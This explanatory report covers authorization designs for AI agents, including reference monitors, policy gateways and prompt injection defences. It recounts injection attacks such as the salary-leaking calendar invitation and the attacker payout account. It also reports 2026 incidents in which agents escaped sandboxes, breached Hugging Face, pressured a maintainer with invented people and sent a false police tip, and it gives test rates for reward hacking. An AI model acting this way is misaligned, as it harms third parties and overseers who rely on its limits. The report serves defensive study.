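# Independent attestation and outside authorities for AI agent permissions

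## Agents, permissions and who decides

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. People use agents to answer customers, book travel, deploy code and move money. Agents need access to somebody's data or accounts to do these jobs, so someone has to decide what they may do. The decision-maker might be the company that trained the model, the business that runs the agent, the owner of the account the agent wants to access, or an outside body. Whoever decides also needs a system that can enforce the decision and some evidence about the agent making the request.

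*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. It distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act on decisions the model makes as it runs. Older software acts on a button click or a completed form, which leaves a clear record of what the user asked for. An agent may instead get a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, from which it has to infer the task and how much authority came with it.

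### From text to action

A language model produces only text. To turn it into an agent, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs. When the model's output contains a request in that format, known as a tool call, the surrounding program runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's input. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

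A model's output can trigger an action in only a few steps. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a parser extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's output, a dispatcher looks up the name in a table, and the function runs with whatever values the model supplied. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain, its rival LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before the tool runs. A format check will reject a garbled account number, but it will usually accept an attacker's because the number is correctly formatted.

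To reach a bank or a mail server, the function presents a credential: a password, key or token. The credential limits the harm an agent can do through its tools. An agent with read-only access to a calendar cannot empty a bank account, however badly the model errs. The credential does not limit harm from what the agent tells people, and any stray credentials the agent can find on its machine increase the harm it can do. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests roughly estimating the exposure by assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

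In practice, the limits on what agents can do are loose. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that put the share of organisations running agents on shared keys at 45.6%, and the share treating an agent as a party with its own identity at only 21.9%. An agent on a shared key can do anything the key's other users can do.

### Who is asking, and whether they may

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. A valid token can authenticate a request without showing that it should be authorized. Surapani and colleagues point out that the token shows the request came from a known program, but not whether the action fits the task a person set.

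One task can need several authorizations, because permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from company records. The assistant needs separate permissions to read the records, pass them to a hosted service for processing, share the draft with a second agent for review, and send the result outside the company.

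Engineers usually split authorization into two parts. NIST, the American standards agency, defines a policy decision point as the component that computes an access decision from the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point as the one that carries out the decision when a request arrives. The two can run on different machines and belong to different organisations. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises how they communicate, so neither has to be built around the other's internals. According to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, a guide to the standard, the enforcement point sends details of the subject, action, resource and context, and the decision point returns allow or deny, plus any extra conditions.

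Mellafe Zuvic tests a control called ScopeGate in a mock payment system where an agent can change the account that receives a merchant's takings. To simulate an attacker having taken over the model, the experiment fixes its output as a request to change the payout account to acct_ATTACKER_999. Under LangChain's normal dispatch, the change goes through. With ScopeGate between the model and the tool, the enforcement point holds the call and sends the tool's name, the arguments and some trusted context to the decision point. The policy covers this tool, so the call passes the first check. The next check compares the account number with the operator's list of verified accounts, which contains only acct_MERCHANT_001. The decision point therefore denies the call without running the later checks, which include a ceiling on amounts and a guard against running the same payment twice. The enforcement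 point drops the call, and the payout account stays unchanged.

For some requests, allow and deny are too coarse a choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third option, review, which sends a lawful but consequential action to a human and records the human's decision. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the agent's host machine, can also defer a decision by holding an effect in a staging area until the point where it would become irreversible. Deferral works for an email, which can wait in an outbox, but less well for a database query if the agent needs the answer for its next step.

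### The reference monitor

The requirements for such a checkpoint are more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run arbitrary programs on it.

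The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and privileges such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, to always be invoked, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed all three requirements. Its memory check lapsed whenever the supervisor program worked on a user's behalf, the supervisor and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, and several teams of testers had broken in.

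The same requirements apply to agents. To keep the guard tamper-proof, Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy derived, even indirectly, from a model's output, because the text that corrupts a proposed payment could also corrupt the list of approved accounts. The requirement that the guard check every request fails if a sub-agent can call the email service by a route that skips the guard. A monitor like the one in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can itself add the credential to a request as it goes out. If the agent has no copy of the credential, a request that bypasses the monitor arrives without one.

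ScopeGate's whole decision procedure fits in about twenty lines of pseudocode, yet an early version had a bug. It allowed a refund whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, because the test "is this greater than the limit?" is false for that value. A suite of 48 attempted bypasses exposed the bug, and the corrected version blocked all 48. Because nobody can test a language model that thoroughly, Surapani and colleagues treat safety training as a useful first filter that reduces the number of bad proposals, and leave the binding decision to a separate component.

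### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A checkpoint can apply its rules correctly and still allow an action when nobody entitled to request it has done so. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, gave its compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer supplied the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

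Each line of the code was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Tymshare tried adding a command to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and carry permission to use it. Under this system, the customer gives the compiler a reference to the output file, and can do so only if they already hold that reference.

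The same mistake is easy to make with agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee with no access to the personnel database who asks an agent that does have access for everyone's salary. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the employee gets around the restriction.

With prompt injection, the request need not come from a user. An attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, a CV or an email, and the model follows them. David C explains that this is so hard to stop because language models lack the separation between commands and data that stopped an older family of attacks on databases. A language model only predicts what comes next in a run of text, so a line in an email and an instruction from the user reach it in the same form. Tymshare could in principle rebuild its compiler, but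 David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully repair it, which leaves designers to limit what a confused model can do.

Models vary widely in how often they try to carry out injected requests. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected request was written to look like part of the user's task. On average, the twelve cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials and the fifteen flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 100%. These were attempts in a sandbox, and newer models have come out since, so the exact figures will date. The variation is a reason not to rely on the model as the final safeguard.

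Surapani and colleagues trace one such attack. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. The user's request created permission only to read that week of the calendar, so the enforcement point refuses the salary lookup, and then the email. No filter had to recognise the instruction as an attack. But the result depends on where the check sits. A checkpoint at the mail server receives a valid token and an external address but no record of the invitation, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A guard beside the model can inspect the proposed email, but cannot link it to the invitation unless another component passes that information on. Only a guard in the program that coordinates the agent's steps, with a record of where each piece of text came from, can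 refuse the email because the invitation prompted it. That guard cannot check calls that bypass the program.

### Three degrees of independence

"Independent" control of agents can mean different things. A control has *technical independence* if it runs outside the agent's process, where the agent cannot change it, which protects against a confused or misbehaving model. It has *organisational independence* if someone other than the operator runs it, which protects against an operator who is careless or does not want to be stopped. It has *financial independence* if the body in charge has no commercial stake in the decision and so loses nothing by refusing permission.

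A permission check can easily be technically independent without being independent in other ways. An operator can install ScopeGate as a separate program beside the agent or as a central gateway, but in both cases the operator still writes the list of approved accounts and can add to it at will. The third option, a library inside the agent's own application, puts ScopeGate outside the model but inside the application's process. South recommends moving decisions to a dedicated authorization server, which works best where one company runs everything. The "external authority" that Anderson wanted to set permissions was also external only to the program, since the Air Force owned the computers and cleared the users.

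Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a managed service, goes a step further. As Surapani and colleagues describe it, every call passes through Amazon's permission system, so one company deploys the agent and another runs the check. But the customer still chooses the permissions, and Amazon earns money when the agent runs. Only a body such as a regulator, or a non-profit that takes no fees from operators, could plausibly have all three kinds of independence.

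### Evidence, judgement and decision

An outside party can contribute to control of an agent in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is attestation, which is signed evidence about an agent, such as which code it is running, that another party can check. SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs identities, supports one form of attestation, in which software verifies properties of a running process before issuing it a short-lived certificate. Stronger forms rely on trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement of exactly what it loaded. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a SPIFFE-style identity proves that one is communicating with a trusted process but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

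Certification is an assessor's judgement that a system meets some standard. Anderson held that it required a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched the design. A certificate covers the system as the assessor found it, but agents change quickly. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. Nobody has deployed new code, so an attestation of the code could give the same result as before even though the certificate no longer describes the agent.

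Authorization is a decision on one request. Even if the agent in the payout test had had a flawless attestation and a certificate issued that morning, denying the request would still have been correct, because the account was not on the list.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that agents need limits, but they disagree about who should set them. AI developers rely heavily on training and on safeguards built into their own products. Security engineers, including David C, want firm limits outside the model, and one school of thought would have the owner of the data or account make the decision on its own servers. The OpenID Foundation and NIST start from existing identity standards, though *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project that leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for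 now. Builders of secure hardware want agents to prove what they are running. Companies that sell agent verification favour certificates and registries. So do supporters of independent verification organizations, which are outside assessors whose qualifications a government has recognised. Advocates of decentralised systems and an open web distrust any central gatekeeper. Legislators, most visibly in the European Union, have begun to write some of the requirements into law.

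## The case for relying on the developer's safeguards

The company that builds an agent already decides much of what it will do. It trains the model, writes the default instructions, watches for attacks and designs the prompts that ask a user for approval before the agent acts. People who would leave these decisions to the company argue that an outside authority would repeat its work with less information. Recent test results partly support this argument.

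### Judgement, knowledge and liability

A fixed rule can only handle situations its author foresaw. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude, the company's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A rule can block the claim and do nothing more. Claude can ask the user whether to look up the company's expense policy before it tries again. Anthropic trains for this by putting the model in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of guessing. On complex tasks Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. (So Claude asks more when the work is harder, though not necessarily at the right moments.)

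Permission prompts let the user decide what an agent may do. In Claude's apps, a person can set each action to run automatically, wait for approval or never run, so the agent might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Anthropic concedes that people sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of steps. Its coding product therefore offers Plan Mode, which first shows the whole plan for the user to edit and approve. This requires less attention, but the user approves the plan before the agent has done the work. If the agent later reads a web page that contains an injected instruction, the approval offers no protection unless the user is still watching.

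A model can review some of an agent's actions instead. OpenAI recommends an "auto-review" mode in Codex, its coding agent, in which another model reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and either blocks it or asks the user. Auto-review is in effect a policy decision point built from a language model. It can use context that ScopeGate's list of approved accounts doesn't include. But it breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no policy should derive from a model's output, and text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

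Developers also have better evidence than anyone else. A bank's server receives a request and a token, while the developer can read the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an action. During the break-in at Hugging Face described below, for example, one agent's chain of thought included the words "This is arguably unauthorized."

The developer can also repair the model, whereas a server that refuses a bad request does not make the next one any less likely. Anthropic, for example, is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

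Existing law gives the companies that deploy agents a reason to be careful. TechTarget's *AI companies claim existing rules can govern agentic AI* reports on an April 2025 panel where Erica Finkle, Meta's AI policy director, argued that consumer protection law, contracts, sector rules and companies' own security tools can serve as guardrails. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, another AI developer, said that an agent inside a business becomes an extension of its IT system, subject to the same security and audit requirements. Bhadelia considered consumer agents riskier because they may encounter unpredictable content with few assurances of security, and acknowledged that there might be gaps for new laws to fill.

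Liability mostly applies after the harm is done, and how far it covers unintended acts is uncertain. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who pointed out that the crime is knowingly hacking a website, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. His point concerns criminal law, and a victim might still have a civil claim.

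The US government has leaned towards self-regulation. In September 2026 President Trump said that top technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The next day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, criticised Trump for failing to pass comprehensive federal rules while industry leaders were warning about the risks. Less than two weeks later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the administration said that AI companies must now notify affected parties and address security incidents, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

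### What the tests measure

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counts the scenarios in which a model uses credentials or files from outside it. The rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

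The test comes close to measuring what a resource owner would want to know, which is whether an agent will use access it finds but was not given. But a share of scenarios does not show how serious each breach was, or what an attacker could have induced the model to do. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

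Results vary far more between companies. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, which means passing a task's check without properly doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end, with 50.9% and 62.8% respectively.

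Cheating differs from exceeding a permission, since a model can fake a result without accessing anyone else's data. A model that never cheats might still obey instructions injected into an email. Gray Swan tests prompt injection separately, and Google did best in those tests. Attackers who had 15 attempts compromised its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download.

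Even the best scores leave a lot of cheating, because agents meet opportunities like these many times a day. Gray Swan wants the rate to be very close to zero. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent that meets 100 independent opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. An ordinary request to a shop's payment server doesn't show whether the agent runs on a model that cheats in one run out of 125 or one that cheats in five out of eight, so a shop that relies on developers' safeguards has to rely on every developer's.

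Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models in its cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, and that when asked later, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases.

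### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running routine tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the models, running as agents, off the internet. Without any human telling them to, the agents used flaws in an internal service to get online, then used leaked credentials and other flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their tasks.

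OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also misused an account at another service and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

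Impossible tasks were part of the cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes extracts from the agents' reasoning that bear on the argument from judgement. Some agents found the board, recognised that what the others were doing was wrong and declined to join in. Another noted that the attack fell outside its task and held back until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization to continue. The model's judgement worked at first, but it then deferred to a peer with no authority to permit anything, whereas a fixed limit on outbound connections would have applied regardless of the message.

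OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

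AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident at the institute in late July. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

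AISI found that no harm resulted, though it judged that several cases came close to causing it. It stopped everything within about an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

One possible excuse is that the agent thought it was in a simulation, and AISI could not at first rule this out. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, even though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

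Anthropic also reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. By September it had scanned 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The excuse is stronger in these cases because the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. Anthropic paused some training and evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

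The October disclosure concerned milder behaviour in more ordinary work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, ran commands on a university's server and took public data without paying the fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local governments. Anthropic described most of this as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given, and judged the real-world impact minimal.

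In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved homicide. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. A model's judgement should fill gaps like this, but Claude's did not. The department's system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

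Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to The Tribune, it also built tools to detect and block such actions, and in the company's tests they stopped every reported case. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the tools would handle unfamiliar ones.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

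Developers can reply that most of this happened in testing, with safeguards reduced to show evaluators what the models could do. AISI said that nobody could buy the configurations it used. OpenAI's agents ran without the filters, instructions and auto-review used in its products. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of evaluation with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. OpenAI also said that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

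This is a good reply to anyone who treats the incidents as a measure of how often a customer's agent will misbehave, but it is a weaker argument that the developer's safeguards are enough. OpenAI made its estimate after it expanded its monitoring and studied what went wrong, and monitoring only helps if someone acts on the alerts.

OpenAI had already received several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over the internal service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The 30-minute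 rule is a sensible response to this history, but OpenAI wrote it, applies it through its own staff, and can change it.

Some of the behaviour also occurred outside tests. In one of the October cases, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying while a researcher at Anthropic was using the model for work. The hundredfold improvement also depends on ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* notes that many companies build their own agents on a developer's model. Those companies choose their own instructions and guardrails, which may be better or worse than the developer's.

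The safeguards were also missing because the organisations running the agents had left them off. They had legitimate reasons, since testers cannot learn what a model could do without filters while every filter is on. But Hugging Face, the software maintainer and the police had no say in the decision.

OpenAI concluded that companies should never assume that any single control is fully robust. It wants each security objective to have multiple, overlapping and independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. Its plan puts one layer of network restrictions at the sandbox and another at the wider cluster, with further controls to prevent a compromised program from changing its own boundaries. These layers are technically independent, but they all belong to OpenAI. The conclusion therefore supports moving limits out of the agent's reach but does not settle whether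 anyone outside the company should set them.

How the incidents came to light offers some evidence for involving outsiders. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. Hugging Face's defences had failed to keep the agents out, but its investigators noticed them before OpenAI did.

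Anthropic does not argue that a well-trained model is enough. *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, its tools, and the environment it runs in. Attackers can exploit a good model through a weakness in any of the other parts. To defend against prompt injection, Anthropic trains the model, monitors traffic and brings in outside testers, but it warns, "Even together, these safeguards are not a guarantee." It urges customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for heads of security, sets the goal of making the risk "legible and bounded".

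Anthropic also wants bodies such as NIST to maintain shared tests of agents, because companies now use their own methods and nobody independently verifies the results. Gray Swan's tracker meets part of that need. iAfrica reports that the startup pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings, although it is also releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. (Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership does not seem to have bought it any favours.)

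## The case for decisions on the resource owner's servers

Supporters of server-side enforcement want the server that carries out an agent's request, or a checkpoint directly in front of it, to decide each action under the resource owner's rules. The owner of a bank account or a database controls that server but cannot retrain the agent or read its chain of thought. The owner also bears the loss when a payment goes wrong, and already knows which suppliers are real and how much money has gone out today. A rule on the server applies equally to every model, however often it cheats.

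Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues for making permission decisions outside the agent. Most deployed systems let the model judge who is making a request and whether that person is authorized to make it. Some add a permission check in the software around the model, but an attacker who takes over that software also controls the check. Kodathala would put the check in a separate trust domain (a set of machines and keys under one party's control) for which the agent has no credentials.

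This argument shows that the check should run on a machine other than the agent's, but not who should own that machine. When a company's agent spends the company's own money, the operator and the resource owner are the same party, and a gateway on the company's servers is enough. When the agent deals with a bank or shop owned by someone else, that business needs its own check to protect it from a careless operator.

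### What the server needs

Suppose a company wants its payment server to pay only the suppliers on a register, but an agent, or an attacker steering it, tries to pay someone else. The server needs to block the ways the agent could still succeed.

The simplest way around the enforcement point is to pay by another route, such as the bank's website. As with Anderson's reference monitor, there must be no route around it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include strict lists of permitted network destinations and sending all traffic through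 a monitored gateway. The agencies advise engineers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a forgotten payment interface also counts as a route around the enforcement point.

Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement must cover both the policy and the keys, because an agent that cannot avoid the policy might change it or steal the keys. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends a proxy that adds a short-lived credential to each request. He warns that putting a password vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret.

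An agent could also borrow somebody else's authority, so the server needs a verified identity for each request. NIST argued in August 2026 that agents need the same identity foundations as people and ordinary programs. If an employee lends the agent a login, nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. Thakker would give every agent its own identity, which is enough for an agent that sorts support tickets for the whole business. An agent that changes a company's computer systems for one engineer should also carry the engineer's identity, and may then do only what both the agent and the engineer are allowed to do.

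The server must deny a request when it can't complete the check, for example because the policy database is offline or the request has no amount in it. This means an outage at the gateway also stops every legitimate payment, but allowing unchecked requests would give attackers a reason to cause outages.

Permission can also outlast the reason for granting it. At a May 2026 workshop described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. They wanted more work on revoking credentials and on containing an agent by cutting its permissions. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion article, calls for enforcement at machine speed because an agent can move across connected systems much faster than a person.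 A server that checks every action against the current policy can apply a revocation to the next request.

The last requirement is a log that the agent cannot alter. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, treats the receiving system's log as evidence and an agent's account of its actions as only a claim. That log may be the only evidence the victim of an attack has. Hugging Face, for example, had to reconstruct the July break-in from its own records.

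### How aiAuthZ decides

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, combines these requirements in one working system. For example, an employee might ask an agent to look up a price on a supplier's website.

The employee's software signs the message before sending it. The signature is an HMAC, a short code that a program computes from a text and a secret key, and that nobody can produce without the key. It covers five items:

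code = HMAC(key; user, session, SHA-256(message), nonce, time)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint, and the nonce is a random number that the software uses only once. The gateway compares the message's time with its own clock and by default rejects anything outside a 300-second window. It then recomputes the code with its copy of the key, which exposes any change to the message or the sender's name. Finally, it checks the nonce against those it has already received, so an attacker who copies a valid message cannot send it again.

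The first verified message ties the session to that employee, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in the same session. The newest verified message becomes the "active" one for a limited time, and every tool call from the agent has to include its identifier. A web page can claim that the owner of the company has approved a transfer, but the claim doesn't change whose authority the call carries. (An agent that works through the night has nobody to send it fresh messages. The design allows for a system identity, which could sign instead, but then the signature no longer shows that a person asked.)

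The call must now pass a role rule. Each user is an owner, member, guest or system, and each tool has a list of the roles that may use it. If the policy doesn't mention a tool, the gateway refuses the call. An argument rule then checks the values in the call, such as file paths, web addresses, recipients and the amount of data to write. The employee's role may permit fetching web pages, but the fetch still fails if the supplier's site isn't on the list of permitted addresses.

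The last check is a rate limit. The gateway counts the calls it allows to each tool and refuses any more once the count reaches the maximum for the period. It does not count refused calls, because an attacker could otherwise use up the allowance with calls that were bound to fail.

Whatever the outcome, the gateway adds an entry to its log. Each entry contains a fingerprint that depends on the entry before:

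hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ)

Here n is the entry's number and hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If somebody edits entry 40, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's fingerprint. Someone with full control of the database could recompute the whole chain, so Kodathala recommends regularly copying the latest fingerprint to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

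The user and the gateway hold the same signing key, so the gateway could forge a user's signature. The log can therefore satisfy the company that runs the gateway, but it can't prove anything to an outside investigator who distrusts that company. Kodathala suggests as an alternative that each user sign with a private key the gateway doesn't have, which would make keys harder to manage and slow down each message.

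### What the aiAuthZ tests found

Kodathala, the preprint's only author, was testing their own system. The tests used 15 models and eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that could use email and files and run commands. Each model faced each scenario five times and was counted as failing to refuse if it made a dangerous tool call in any of the five runs.

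Among the models that completed all eight scenarios without the gateway, Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused the fewest, three each. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max refused one of the four scenarios it attempted before its provider's usage limits cut the test short. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any model. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, compared with one to twelve seconds for the model calls.

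The score was perfect because the test identified the caller as a non-owner and every attack needed a tool that the policy reserved for owners. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy which denies a tool will obviously block it, but values the result because the gateway gave the same answer whichever model sent the call. A related test hid one instruction to leak data in the middle of a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but complied at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Because the gateway never reads the log, it blocked all 12 attempts across five models.

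Kodathala also ran nine cases from the same study without the signature-based identity check, using only the argument rules. The full system blocked all nine, while the argument rules alone blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the real owner also needs, such as the one that runs commands. Without an identity check, a policy has to allow that tool for both of them or for neither.

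The most realistic trial used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, with Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model faced 20 pairings of a user's task with an injected instruction. No attack succeeded against either model before Kodathala added any defence. The models still made seven calls that served the attacker, including payments, changes to scheduled transfers and two password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. With spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, two of the 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded, compared with none when it had no defence.

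A list of known payees blocked the attack in that trial. The signatures didn't help, because the injected instruction arrived while the agent was working for the genuine user. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, so the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. Kodathala concedes that the gateway therefore did more harm than good for a model that was already resisting the attack.

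Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ with a good policy check inside the agent's own process. The results so far support fixed rules and verified users, but they don't measure how much safety comes from moving the rules to another machine. The case for the move still rests mainly on the argument that an attacker who controls the process controls everything in it.

### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the Open Agent Passport, an open specification that reduces authorization to one function:

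authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

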